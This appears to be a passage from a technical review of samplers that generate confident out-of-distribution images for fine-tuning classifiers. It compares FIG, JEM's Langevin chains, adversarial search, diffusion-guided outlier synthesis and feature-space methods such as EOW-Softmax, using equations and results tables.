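Let L be the largest curvature and m the smallest. In the direction with curvature m, each step at half the largest stable step size multiplies the average distance from the minimum by 1 − m/L. Reducing that distance to a tenth of its starting value takes about 2.3 × L/m steps.

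| Ratio of largest to smallest curvature | Steps to cover 90% of the distance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 22 |
| 100 | 230 |
| 10,000 | about 23,000 |

The standard remedy is preconditioning, which takes larger steps in the gentle directions and scales the noise to match. FIG's sign steps do something similar for individual pixels, because every pixel moves by the same amount however small its gradient. They don't help if the gentle direction is a combination of pixels. Suppose the energy of two pixels is

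$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(100u^2 + v^2\right), \qquad u = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}, \quad v = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

The two components of the gradient have the same sign unless v is more than 100 times as large as u. Sign steps therefore nearly always move both pixels in the same direction, which leaves only the noise to change the difference between them. Image classifiers respond to patterns that span many pixels, so much of their stiffness probably also comes from combinations of pixels.

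Stiffness is a smaller problem for FIG than for JEM because FIG can stop once movement in the steep directions has made the classifier confident. The input's position along the gentle directions then stays close to random, which adds variety. JEM has to produce realistic images, so it needs accurate positions along the gentle directions as well.

### Barriers

Low-energy regions are often separated by ridges of higher energy, and a chain can cross a ridge only if the noise carries it uphill. The density at the top of a ridge of height $b$ is $e^b$ times lower than at the bottom of the valley, and the average time to escape grows at the same rate. The factor $e^b$ is about 148 for $b = 5$ and about 22,000 for $b = 10$.

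Kramers' formula, a classic result from physics, turns this into an approximate number of steps. For the Langevin diffusion in one dimension, the average time to cross is

$$\tau \approx \frac{4\pi}{\sqrt{a_{\text{bottom}}\, a_{\text{top}}}}\; e^{b}$$

where the two a's are the sizes of the curvature at the bottom of the valley and the top of the barrier. If both are 1 and the step size is 0.1, a chain needs about 19,000 steps to cross a barrier of height 5 and 2.8 million for a height of 10.

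The effective height of a barrier is the energy difference divided by the temperature. JEM's settings correspond to a nominal temperature of 0.00005, so an energy difference of 0.0005 gives an effective height of 10. The noise in JEM therefore almost never carries a chain over a barrier, although a large gradient step may jump across a narrow one. Most of the variety in the samples must come from new starting images and changes in the network's weights.

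FIG uses far more noise, so a barrier that involves a single pixel is easy to cross. Barriers that involve thousands of pixels are a different matter. In the two-class linear example, sign steps with noise settled at a gap of about 30 between the logits. Suppose the energy is low when the classifier is confident in either class, so that chains can settle at 30 or at −30. To get from one to the other, a chain has to pass through images with a gap near 0. There are many more such images, which makes the crossing easier, but the drift pushes every pixel away from them. Taking both effects into account, the barrier has an effective height of

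$$3{,}072 \times \log(\sinh 1) \approx 496$$

The waiting time grows with $e^{496}$, so no chain will ever make the crossing.

In this example, the starting image almost entirely determines where the chain ends. The gap starts within about 1 of zero, and the first sign step moves it by 4.8 toward whichever class is ahead. Running the chain longer wouldn't produce the other class, but starting a new one would about half the time. When barriers are this high, many short chains are a better use of computation than one long chain. This is a stronger argument for FIG's fresh starts than the speed of each chain is.

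### A target that moves

Each update to the classifier changes the energy function, so a single library of samples may not be enough for all of the fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues tested this by drawing samples from a frozen copy of the original classifier. Detection was worse than when they sampled from the current version, and they concluded that fixing some errors creates new ones. They also tried using FIG from the start of training, on a randomly initialised network. This worked less well than fine-tuning a trained classifier, so there is no reason to sample throughout training.

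JEM's replay buffer relies on the energy changing slowly. Each update uses 64 of the buffer's 10,000 images, so on average about 156 updates pass before the sampler continues a stored image's chain. By then the image's energy may be quite different from when the sampler stored it.

Knopov's results suggest that samples stored in the buffer can eventually ruin training. All four JEM runs progressed normally until they collapsed between epochs 115 and 132. In the two runs with records of the collapse, the average energy of the buffer samples jumped from about −0.3 to 37 or 38, while the energy of the training images changed by only about 1. The largest weight gradient in an epoch, typically about 13, reached at least 75,000. Test accuracy fell to between 12% and 24%.

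This pattern matches an explanation that Grathwohl and colleagues had proposed, in which a single buffer image with unusually high energy causes an enormous update. Knopov did not keep the per-batch records needed to confirm it. The learning rate had already reached its lowest value, and Grathwohl and colleagues had found that limiting gradient size didn't solve the problem. FIG avoids this failure because it doesn't store samples.

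### Changing the sampler

Knopov's main experiment tested whether a better sampler would help JEM. It adapted the predictor-corrector sampler from diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. The predictor moves the image from one noise level to the next, and the corrector then takes Langevin steps at the new level. The predictor's step is proportional to the difference between successive levels, so it would have length zero in JEM, which has only one noise level. Knopov therefore replaced it with a gradient step without noise.

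The adapted sampler alternates between steps with and without noise, which halves JEM's already tiny nominal temperature. With the same number of gradient evaluations, it brought no detectable benefit:

- When Knopov used it throughout training, the average AUROC over five OOD datasets was 70.8%, compared with 70.2% for Langevin dynamics. Two runs with the same sampler differed by up to 1.5 points.
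- When Knopov used it to generate images from noise in 1,000 gradient evaluations, the results were worse. The Fréchet inception distance (FID; lower is better) was 57.8 instead of 52.9.
- When Knopov used it to adjust test images before scoring them, the AUROC differed from that of Langevin dynamics by less than 0.7 points in all ten comparisons.

Two runs per sampler are too few to rule out a small benefit. Knopov estimates that a proper test would take about 12 runs per sampler and 680 GPU-hours. The experiment also covers only a narrow range of samplers. Both are close to plain gradient descent at JEM's noise level, so it is not surprising that they behave alike. The comparison gives no evidence about preconditioning or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which change how far a chain moves in each direction.

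In the third test, Knopov found that running 20 sampling steps on images before scoring them took extra computation and made JEM worse at detecting OOD images on every dataset. In the better of the two network states tested, the steps reduced the AUROC on SVHN from 56.8% to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing.

Another option is to train the energy function at many noise levels, as diffusion models do. Heavy noise blurs the distribution and lowers its barriers, so a chain can move freely at first and settle as the noise decreases. EGC, a classifier that is also a diffusion model, generates more realistic CIFAR-10 images than JEM, with an FID of 3.30 compared with 38.4. But it takes 1,000 steps to generate an ImageNet image, and because it is trained to produce realistic images, sampling from it would not reveal the confident errors of an existing classifier.

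### Replacing Langevin steps with adversarial search

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, keep JEM's energy function but remove the noise. Their search usually starts from a photograph outside the training data and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\frac{\nabla E(x_t)}{\|\nabla E(x_t)\|}$$

Every step has length η, so the image moves at most ηT in T steps, however steep the energy becomes. In JEM, the steps grow with the gradient, whose size can change greatly during training.

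Yin and colleagues also change the loss. JEM pushes up the energy of every sample with the same weight, even if the energy is already very high. They instead weight each sample by $1/(1 + e^{E})$, which is 0.5 at an energy of 0, 0.00005 at 10, and about $10^{-16}$ at 37, the level that the buffer samples reached in Knopov's collapsed runs. Such an outlier would have practically no effect on the network.

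This method reached an FID of 9.12 on CIFAR-10, and no training run diverged. Yin and colleagues attribute JEM's instability largely to Langevin sampling, but there are two reasons to doubt that the sampler is the main cause.

The first reason comes from the method's forerunner, *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, in which Yin, Li and Rohde (2022) combined the noise-free search with the ordinary EBM loss. The difference between the average energies of real and generated images quickly grew until it overflowed, even at a learning rate of one millionth. They concluded that the stability comes largely from the loss. The second reason is that SADA-JEM, which still uses Langevin dynamics but trains the network to have a smoother energy surface, did well in Yin and colleagues' own comparison. Its FID of 9.41 was nearly as good as theirs, and its accuracy was higher (95.5%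 instead of 91.9%).

The noise-free search takes 40 or 50 steps on CIFAR-10, at least as many as JEM. Most of the saving in computation comes from splitting training into two stages. The first trains only the classifier, or uses an existing one, and the second adds the search. In total, training takes 1.05 to 1.56 times as much computation as standard adversarial training, which is itself computationally intensive because it runs an attack on every training image. FIG gets a similar saving by starting from a trained classifier.

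Yin and colleagues also use their samples differently, raising the energy of the images they find, whereas FIG lowers the classifier's confidence on its samples. The adversarial method closest to FIG is RATIO, which starts from OOD photographs, searches near them for inputs the classifier is confident about, and trains it to be unsure about those inputs. Yin and colleagues report that RATIO generally detects OOD inputs better than their own method, although RATIO's generated images are less realistic, with an FID of 21.96. They attribute the difference in detection to RATIO's objective. A sampler that produces more realistic images is therefore not necessarily better for repairing a classifier's confidence.

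Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, combine the two kinds of search. Their method keeps JEM's Langevin chains and adds a second search of five steps, which starts from a training image and moves uphill in energy within a small neighbourhood. Training then lowers the energy of the result. These are altered pictures of known classes, so the second search doesn't look for OOD inputs. It does show how much the Langevin chains contribute when another search is present:

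| Training terms | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | FID | Collapsed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial classification only | 88.95% | 173.53 | At epoch 41 |
| With the uphill search | 89.84% | 42.57 | No |
| With the uphill search and Langevin chains | 90.37% | 39.67 | No |

The uphill search accounts for nearly all of the improvement in image quality, while the Langevin chains add a little to both measures. This comparison used a faster variant of JEM, and the full method took 32 hours on a consumer GPU. A practitioner with less time could probably leave out the chains and lose little if the goal is a classifier that is accurate, hard to attack and able to generate images. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the chains matter for OOD detection.

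### Learned samplers

A generator network can replace the chain. It turns random numbers into an image in one forward pass and is trained to produce images with low energy. Training must also reward variety, since otherwise the generator could produce the single lowest-energy image every time. Sricharan and Srivastava's generator of confident OOD inputs is trained similarly, but for low entropy.

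A trained generator removes nearly all the passes that a 40-step chain needs for each sample. But it has to be trained alongside the classifier and adapt whenever the classifier changes. FIG's chains need no adaptation because they use the current classifier's gradient directly. A generator can also stop producing some kinds of images without visibly changing the average energy.

VERA trains a generator to replace JEM's chains. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, it improved the FID from 38.4 to 30.5 and the accuracy from 92.9% to 93.2%. A compromise is to generate starting images with a generator and run a short chain from each. Yin, Li and Rohde point out that the time a chain takes depends on how close its starting distribution is to the target. For FIG, the potential time saving is small because generating the samples for one epoch on CIFAR-10 takes only nine seconds.

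### What longer chains buy

For models that generate images, longer searches usually give more realistic results, but the classifier becomes less accurate. Yin and colleagues trained several networks with different numbers of steps:

| Dataset and network | Steps in training | FID | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 40 → 50 | 9.12 → 7.57 | 91.9% → 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 45 → 50 | 10.73 → 9.53 | 65.8% → 60.1% |
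| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15 → 30 | 6.87 → 5.28 | 61.3% → 56.0% |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-4 | 30 → 65 | 6.23 → 4.94 | 64.5% → 58.8% |

On CIFAR-100, adding five steps lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points. FIG doesn't require realistic images, so there is little reason to accept lower accuracy in exchange for more realism.

Long searches are also unnecessary early in training. Yin, Li and Rohde found that using 25 steps gave better images than using 5, but training took longer. Gradually increasing the number from 0 to 25 during training was faster than using 25 throughout. The same schedule might suit FIG, because its first chains search a classifier with many confident errors that are easy to find, while later chains search one that training has already repaired.

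Sample quality depends on more than the number of steps. In Knopov's JEM, images from the replay buffer had an FID of 44.5, while images generated by 1,000 fresh steps from noise on the same network had a worse FID of 52.9. The buffer images did not benefit from more computation, since the average chain in the buffer lasts about 800 steps. Unlike the fresh images, they came from chains that had continued as the network changed during training, and the network had trained on them.

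### Checking what the chains missed

On CIFAR-10, the average confidence on FIG's samples falls during fine-tuning from nearly 1 to about 0.1, the lowest possible with ten classes. This is weak evidence that no confident errors remain, because a different search might still find some.

Yin, Li and Rohde demonstrated the problem using a network that took points in a square as input. It was trained to give high outputs for data near the centre and lower outputs wherever the search ended. When the searches started from points all over the square, training removed the false peaks outside the data. When they all started in one corner, false peaks remained elsewhere because no search had reached them. The effect also appeared on CIFAR-10, where the most varied of three collections of starting images gave the best results.

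A simple way to check the repaired classifier is to attack it with a different search. Yin, Li and Rohde report results for CIFAR-10 classifiers with SVHN as the OOD data. Outlier exposure had an AUROC of 99.4% on ordinary SVHN images, but 0.6% after an attack altered them so that the detector would score them as in-distribution. For RATIO, which includes such a search in its training, the AUROC fell from 96.5% to 81.3%. A high score on an ordinary benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the errors that a thorough search could find. For FIG, the new search should start from photographs as well as noise.

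The Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use to judge how many species a survey has missed, also gives a rough measure of how much a search has yet to find. For example, if 1,000 chains run on a fixed classifier, and grouping their final images by similarity leaves 40 groups with only one image, the chance that the next chain finds something new is about 40/1,000, or 4%. The result depends on how similar two images must be to count as the same, and it applies only to regions that chains can reach from the starting points used.

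Wang–Landau sampling, a method from statistical physics, estimates what share of all possible inputs receives each value of the classifier's output. Random sampling can't measure very small shares. In the two-class linear example, about two in a million uniform random images have a confidence above 0.99 in the first class. The share with a gap of at least 30, where FIG's chains settle, is about $10^{-203}$.

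The method works as follows:

1. Divide the range of outputs into bins and give every bin b the same estimated volume g(b).
2. Propose a small random change to the current image. If the change would move it from bin a to bin b, accept it with probability min(1, g(a)/g(b)).
3. Multiply the estimate for the bin the image is now in by a factor f, such as 2.7.
4. When the chain has visited all the bins about equally often, replace f with its square root and continue. Stop when f is almost 1.

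Each visit to a bin raises its estimated volume and makes the chain less likely to return, which pushes the chain out of common outputs and into rare ones. If two bins have estimated volumes of 1 and 0.001, the chain always accepts a move into the rare bin but accepts the reverse move with probability 0.001. Once the chain visits all bins equally often, the estimates are approximately proportional to the true volumes.

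Running this before and after fine-tuning would show whether FIG had reduced the total volume of confidently classified inputs or only removed the ones its chains could reach. It would take a lot of computation because the chain moves between bins roughly at random. With 100 bins, crossing the range once takes at least on the order of 10,000 steps, and reliable estimates require many crossings. Visiting the bins equally often also doesn't guarantee even coverage within them, since two separate regions with the same confidence fall into the same bin.

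A volume estimate also doesn't measure practical importance, because nearly all possible images look like noise and photographs contribute almost nothing to the estimate. A classifier could pass this test and still be confidently wrong about a picture of a teapot, so searches that start from real photographs would still be necessary.

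## What kind of inputs the chains find

FIG needs OOD samples that the classifier is confident about, but its energy function is meant to reward only confidence, not whether a sample is OOD. With an ordinary classifier, most of the chains probably still end at OOD images, which look more like noise than photographs. The same kind of search on a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks can produce recognisable objects. Realistic OOD images require a second model that has learned what natural images look like.

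### The samples before and after fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues examined samples from a ResNet-18 before and after fine-tuning, on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They generated 1,000 samples, kept those with confidence above 0.9, and plotted them alongside a tenth of the ID test images using t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. The samples lay apart from the clusters of known classes before fine-tuning and inside them afterwards. They conclude that the early samples tend to be OOD and the late ones ID, because fine-tuning has made confident OOD images hard to find.

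They also ran chains of 10,000 steps to produce more detailed images, some of which the classifiers labelled "Dog" or "Digit 6". The "Dog" images from the fine-tuned classifier have more dark regions than those from the original. The original classifier's "Digit 6" images are irregular, while the fine-tuned classifier's contain dark lines that form a blurry 6.

The images from these long chains are a misleading guide to the training samples. FIG's short training chains add heavy noise at every step, but the noise has almost vanished by the end of a 10,000-step chain, so the final image is much smoother. The blurry 6 also comes from a few selected images of one class, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how often such shapes appeared.

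### What the t-SNE plots can show

t-SNE starts by turning distances into neighbour probabilities. Point i gives point j a share proportional to $e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, where d is the distance between them. The method chooses σ separately for each point so that every point has the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then looks for positions on the plane that reproduce these shares.

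Adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the shares unchanged, because it multiplies all of a point's terms by the same factor. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within clusters and 9 between them, so points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance reduces that ratio to 1.004, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that a plot does not reveal how well separated the original clusters were. They also prove that t-SNE cannot show one point as very far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside the clusters.

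The treatment of outliers matters most for the plot after fine-tuning, which probably contains few generated samples. On CIFAR-10, the average confidence had fallen to about 0.1, the lowest possible value. If it was 0.12, at most 25 of the 1,000 samples could have had confidence above 0.9. At a typical perplexity of 30, t-SNE uses roughly 30 neighbours for each point, so some neighbours of these samples would have to be ID images, and t-SNE would pull the samples toward them even if they were far away. Before fine-tuning, there were enough confident samples to form their own groups, so part of the change between the plots may come from the number of generated samples plotted.

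Even a better plotting method might not show whether the samples inside the ID clusters are ID images, as Zhao and colleagues believe, or errors that fine-tuning missed. The paper does not specify which representation was plotted, but it was probably the classifier's internal features. The classifier computes its logits from those features, so an image it confidently labels "dog" may well have features similar to a dog's, whatever the image shows. An OOD image with a dog's features is the kind of error that FIG should remove.

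### Are most of the samples really OOD?

The energy function does not ensure that samples are OOD, although Zhao and colleagues assume that most are. The classifier is also confident about real photographs of dogs, and during fine-tuning they measured lower energy for ID images than for generated ones. A single ID photograph is therefore typically more probable under the energy-based distribution than a single generated image.

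The assumption is still plausible, because natural images are a very small share of all possible images. Good generative models can encode CIFAR-10 images in about 3 bits per pixel value, compared with 8 bits in the raw data. By that measure, images resembling CIFAR-10 make up roughly $2^{-5 \times 3{,}072}$, or $10^{-4{,}624}$, of all possible images of that size. A chain that starts from noise will not reach one by chance, so the gradient would have to move it there.

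Even then, FIG's short chains would at best produce a faint dog under heavy noise.

Indirect evidence also comes from FIG, which generally worked less well when the samples came from a network with a different architecture. Most good classifiers agree about photographs of dogs, so samples that are useful for only one network probably exploit its peculiarities.

Detection declined somewhat when Zhao and colleagues generated more than one sample for every ten training images, and they suspect that the larger number of ID samples caused the decline. This explanation doesn't fit their loss function, which averages the penalty over the generated samples. Drawing more samples increases the number of ID and OOD samples proportionally, so the ID samples' weight in the average doesn't change.

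A more direct test would be to show the samples to people, or to several independently trained classifiers, and count how many they recognise. The count matters because training on a sample that does show a dog teaches the classifier to be unsure about dogs. Zhao and colleagues expect the ordinary loss on ID data to outweigh this effect.

### Why robust classifiers draw recognisable objects

The gradients of an adversarially trained classifier can turn a rough starting image into a recognisable ship, while those of an ordinary classifier tend to produce noise-like patterns.

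*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* explains the difference with the chosen-logit energy, $-f_y(x)$. Ordinary training only requires the correct logit to exceed the others at the training images, so a photograph need not have lower energy than its surroundings. In the paper's plot of an ordinary classifier's energy around a CIFAR-10 photograph, the energy changes sharply and the lowest values lie some distance away. A chain that moves downhill on this surface is likely to end far from real images.

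In adversarial training, the attack finds a nearby image with higher energy, and the weight update then lowers the energy there. Repeating these steps makes the energy low and flat around the data. Training an energy-based model produces a similar energy surface by finding low-energy images away from the data and raising their energy.

The two-class linear example shows how this restricts the patterns a classifier can use. Its 3,072 weights each have size 1/32, for a total of 96. A typical attack can change each pixel value by 8/255 of the full range, or 0.063 on the scale from −1 to 1. This can shift the gap between the logits by 6, enough to raise the confidence from 0.5 to 0.998. To limit the shift to 1, training would have to reduce the total size of the weights to 16. The classifier could then separate the classes well only by using patterns with strong contrast, such as outlines or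 large patches of colour. A chain would have to produce those patterns to reach a high logit.

The best support for the energy account comes from classifiers trained on images with random noise instead of attacks. Adding random noise also produces nearby images with higher energy, though less efficiently than an attack. Three classifiers were trained at different noise levels. At 8/255, it was hard to recognise anything in the images the classifier generated. At 16/255 the shape of a ship was visible, and at 24/255 cars, birds and ships were recognisable. The three classifiers had almost the same accuracy, so better classification does not explain the difference.

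Other evidence in the paper is weaker. The energy plots cover one photograph and two random directions out of 3,072. The paper also reports a Fisher score, which should be lower when the energy's gradient matches the gradient of the true data distribution more closely:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla E\|^2 - \mathrm{tr}(\nabla^2 E)\right]$$

The score was 6.97 for an ordinary classifier and 2.83 for an adversarially trained one. But the logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so the second term is zero almost everywhere and the score measures only how flat the energy is. A constant energy function, which could not generate anything, would score 0, better than every network in the comparison. The energy has to be flat near the data and also rise farther away.

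Chains that used the energy $-f_y(x)$ produced better images than chains that used $-\log p(y \mid x)$, although the second is a better measure of confidence.

Whether FIG's assumption that its samples are OOD holds depends on the classifier. Chains run on an adversarially trained classifier might produce images of the known classes, and the penalty would then make the classifier less confident about those classes. It is unclear how often this would happen, because the standard method for generating images from robust classifiers starts from a Gaussian fitted to pictures of the chosen class, while FIG starts from uniform noise. FIG's own fine-tuning could have a similar effect by removing the noise images that the classifier labels confidently and leaving the paths that lead to class-like images. The blurry 6 fits this explanation. If such images are common late in fine-tuning, continuing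 to penalise them could do more harm than good.

### Rare members of the known classes

A diffusion model learns from real images, so it provides information about them that a classifier lacks. At each denoising step, a sampler can add a gradient from another network to steer the image toward a desired property.

Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues, in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, steer toward unusual members of a chosen class. They fit a Gaussian to a classifier's features for each class y, with mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$, and define hardness as the negative log-likelihood of an image's features φ(x):

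$$H(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(\phi(x)-\mu_y)^\top \Sigma_y^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_y) + \log\det\Sigma_y + k\log 2\pi\Big]$$

An image is hard if its features are far from the class mean, after allowing for the normal variation within the class. During sampling, Sehwag and colleagues replace the covariance with the identity matrix for numerical stability, so hardness becomes half the squared distance from the class mean, plus a constant.

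Steering only toward hardness can produce unrealistic images, because a badly generated image is also far from the class average. Sehwag and colleagues therefore add another gradient, from a network trained to tell real images from generated ones, to keep the samples realistic.

Hard images are rare in ordinary sampling. Sehwag and colleagues needed 16.8 days on one A100 to generate 5,000 ImageNet images in the hardest range by sampling at random and discarding the rest, but only 2.8 days with steering. The images do not appear to be copies of training images, since their average distance to the nearest one, measured in a classifier's features, was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for real validation images. However, some of the hardness came from zooming, a different viewpoint or a changed background.

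These samples are supposed to belong to a known class, so they are not OOD. A classifier should recognise an unusual water tower, so penalising its confidence, as FIG does, would be a mistake. Such images are better used to test a classifier, or to train it with the correct labels.

### Images near the boundary

SynOOD, the method in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaces the subject of an ID photograph while keeping its general appearance.

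1. A language model that accepts images lists the things in a photograph other than its main subject. For a photograph of a panda, these might be bamboo, a leaf and a railing.
2. A diffusion model adds noise to the photograph and redraws it with the list as a prompt.
3. An ordinary ResNet-50 computes JEM's energy for the new image, and a gradient step changes the added noise so as to lower that energy.
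4. The process runs for three rounds.

An energy-based detector scores an image as more in-distribution (ID) when its energy is lower. The prompt moves the image's content away from the known class, while the gradient lowers its energy and so moves it toward what the detector accepts. A hard sample in this method is an image with new content that the detector still classifies as ID. In the paper's examples, an hourglass becomes a sky with clouds and vines, and lipsticks become flowers.

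SynOOD is the realistic method closest to FIG, since both use gradients to lower a classifier's energy. But SynOOD changes a diffusion model's input noise instead of the pixels. It also adds no fresh noise between gradient steps, so it is an optimiser, not a Langevin sampler.

Training on SynOOD's images reduced the average FPR95 of a detector based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, from 25.4% to 14.3%. Training on images generated from text prompts alone reduced it only to 21.9%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient, because only SynOOD's images start from ID photographs. The original subject also may not always disappear. One example shows a cheeseburger separated into its ingredients, which some people would still call a cheeseburger.

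*GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same energy in the opposite direction. As a diffusion model generates an image of a known class, the method pushes the image toward higher energy, which makes the detector more likely to reject it. A variant pushes the image's features away from those of its neighbours in the training set. The size of the push determines how hard the sample is. Gao and colleagues argue that samples too close to the ID data are indistinguishable from it, while samples too far away are too easy to teach the classifier much. They therefore combine samples from 25 settings instead of choosing a single best one.

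### Images with low likelihood

Mukherjee, Milne and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Outlier Generation via Controlling the Radon-Nikodym Derivative*, do not use a classifier at all. For them, outliers are samples whose log-likelihoods under the diffusion model are lower than usual by a chosen average amount, ρ. They obtain such samples by multiplying the model's density p(x) by a function z of the log-likelihood. By the chain rule, the score of the new density q is the old score multiplied by a number:

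$$\nabla \log q(x) = \big[1 + c(\log p(x))\big]\,\nabla \log p(x), \qquad c(u) = \frac{d \log z(u)}{du}$$

The diffusion model already estimates $\nabla \log p$, so it needs no retraining.

In practice, Mukherjee and colleagues use a constant $c_0$ for c and phase it in as the noise decreases. With a constant, q is proportional to $p^{1+c_0}$, which is the original density at a higher temperature. Under their approximation for n-dimensional data,

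$$1 + c_0 = \frac{1}{1 + 2\rho/n}$$

For CIFAR-10, where n is 3,072, a target of ρ = 250 gives a power of 0.86, or a temperature of 1.16. By contrast, JEM's sampler uses a temperature far below 1. Targets between 50 and 250 produced actual shifts between 71 and 342, and at moderate settings the samples still looked like CIFAR-10 images.

Low likelihood is a questionable measure of how unusual an image is. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) found that diffusion models assign their highest likelihoods to blurry or cartoon-like images, even when the training data contain no cartoons. On a dataset of faces, it found a 97% correlation between an image's log-likelihood and its information content, measured by compressed file size. *Devil is in the Details* (2025) also concludes that negative log-likelihood measures image detail well. Lowering the likelihood may therefore add texture more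 than it adds unfamiliar objects.

Sehwag and colleagues had already decided against using likelihood because, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, a diffusion model's likelihood estimates correlated poorly with how isolated each image was in feature space. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether their samples mislead a classifier.

| Method | What it samples | What makes a sample hard | Does it show a known class? |
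|---|---|---|---|
| FIG | Any pixel pattern | The classifier is confident | Probably rarely, with an ordinary classifier |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Images of a chosen class | Its features are far from the class average | Yes, by design |
| SynOOD | ID photographs with the subject replaced | The detector takes it for ID | Not if the replacement succeeds |
| Gao and colleagues | Images pushed away from a known class | It lies close to the detector's boundary | Depends on the size of the push |
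| Mukherjee and colleagues | Images from a flattened image distribution | It has low likelihood under the diffusion model | Probably often, since nothing excludes it |

### Confident noise or realistic outliers

FIG's chains can reach any pattern of pixels, so they can expose errors that no photograph would trigger. A diffusion model excludes most of those patterns, but its samples look more like the images a classifier will receive in use.

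Experiments by Hein and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues showed that fixing one kind of error does not necessarily fix the other. Which errors matter more depends on the application. A factory camera will record unfamiliar objects but hardly ever optimised noise, whereas a website that accepts uploads may receive images designed to fool its classifier.

Realistic samples also take longer to generate. Generating 5,000 samples of 224 × 224 pixels takes 23 seconds at the rate Zhao and colleagues measured, whereas Sehwag and colleagues needed 1.9 days for 5,000 images of 256 × 256 pixels, even in the easiest range they timed. SynOOD uses far fewer denoising steps, but it generates its images once, before training, so unlike FIG's samples, they cannot change as the classifier changes.

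Combining the two approaches takes more than adding a confidence term to an image model. If a diffusion model has learned to draw dogs, steering it toward images that the classifier labels "dog" will mostly produce dogs, which the classifier has labeled correctly. The more realistic the samples are, the less confidence alone indicates an error. Something other than the classifier, such as the prompt in SynOOD, has to ensure that the image doesn't show a dog. For example, one could prompt a diffusion model for teapots and search the results for one that the classifier labels "dog" with high confidence.

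## Sampling in feature space instead of pixel space

A sampler can change features instead of pixels. It takes the features that an intermediate layer computes from an image, changes them, and passes the result to the later layers. This takes much less computation, but the samples are no longer images. Most feature-space methods also search for features far from the training data rather than features the classifier is confident about.

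### What is gained and what is lost

Feature-space sampling splits the network into two parts. The first, g, turns an image x into features z = g(x), and the second turns the features into logits. Each Langevin step then requires the gradient through only the second part, instead of through the whole network as in pixel space. The update is otherwise the same, with z in place of x.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Open-World Uncertainty Modeling for Confidence Calibration*, measured the saving by running the same method at four depths of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. They also measured the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sorted test predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

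| Where the chains run | Seconds per training iteration | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 25.15 | 73.94% | 1.89% |
| After stage 1 | 10.31 | 73.21% | 2.09% |
| After stage 2 | 5.21 | 73.48% | 1.73% |
| After stage 3 | 2.37 | 73.05% | 2.17% |

Moving the chains to the deepest position made training 10.6 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than one point, and the calibration error showed no clear trend. Wang and colleagues also favor sampling features because they expect the smoother feature space to give more reliable gradients, but they did not test this separately.

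The main drawback is that a sampled feature vector, which researchers call a virtual outlier, may not correspond to any image. For example, the last features of a ResNet are averages of ReLU outputs, so they are never negative, but a chain can easily make some of them negative. No image would produce such a vector, so training on it corrects an error that cannot occur. One could check a virtual outlier by searching for an image with similar features, although the search would probably return something that looks like noise.

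A loss on virtual outliers also cannot directly correct some errors. If g gives a picture of an airplane the same features as a cat, the later layers cannot tell the two apart, so lowering the confidence on those features would lower it on cats too. Li and colleagues found a real example in dogs whose features were mixed in with those of cats. Only a change to g can separate such images, and a loss on a virtual outlier does not change g directly, because g did not compute that vector. FIG's penalty applies to images, so it can change every layer.

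Features also have no natural limits, unlike pixel values, so a chain can make a classifier confident just by moving far away.

### EOW-Softmax

The method of Wang and colleagues, EOW-Softmax (energy-based open-world softmax), gives the classifier an extra class for inputs that belong to none of the K known ones. The network computes K + 1 logits, and the softmax turns them into probabilities $h_1$ to $h_{K+1}$. Write u for the last one, the probability of the extra class. The energy is its logarithm:

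$$E(z) = \log u(z)$$

An energy of −0.69 means u = 0.5, and an energy of −4.6 means u = 0.01. Going downhill therefore leads to features that the network treats as belonging to a known class. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ID}}[-\log h_y] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{samples}}[-\log u]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second term raises u at the points where the chains end. Since the known classes share the remaining probability, raising u to 0.9 limits the confidence in any of them to 0.1. Wang and colleagues tried three values of λ, and λ = 0.1 gave the lowest calibration error.

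The chains take 100 steps with a step size of 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. This gives a nominal temperature of 0.0000005, a hundredth of JEM's, so, as in JEM, nearly all the variety in the samples has to come from the starting points.

A downhill step pushes the extra logit down with strength 1 − u and each known logit up with strength $h_k$. If u is close to 1, these strengths are all close to zero, so a chain that starts there hardly moves. Using entropy as the energy has the same weakness. If u is close to 0, the extra logit still gets nearly the full push, so a chain does not slow down once it has found a confident error. In an unbounded feature space, the distribution also cannot be normalized, for the same reason as FIG's, because $e^{-E} = 1/u$ is never below 1.

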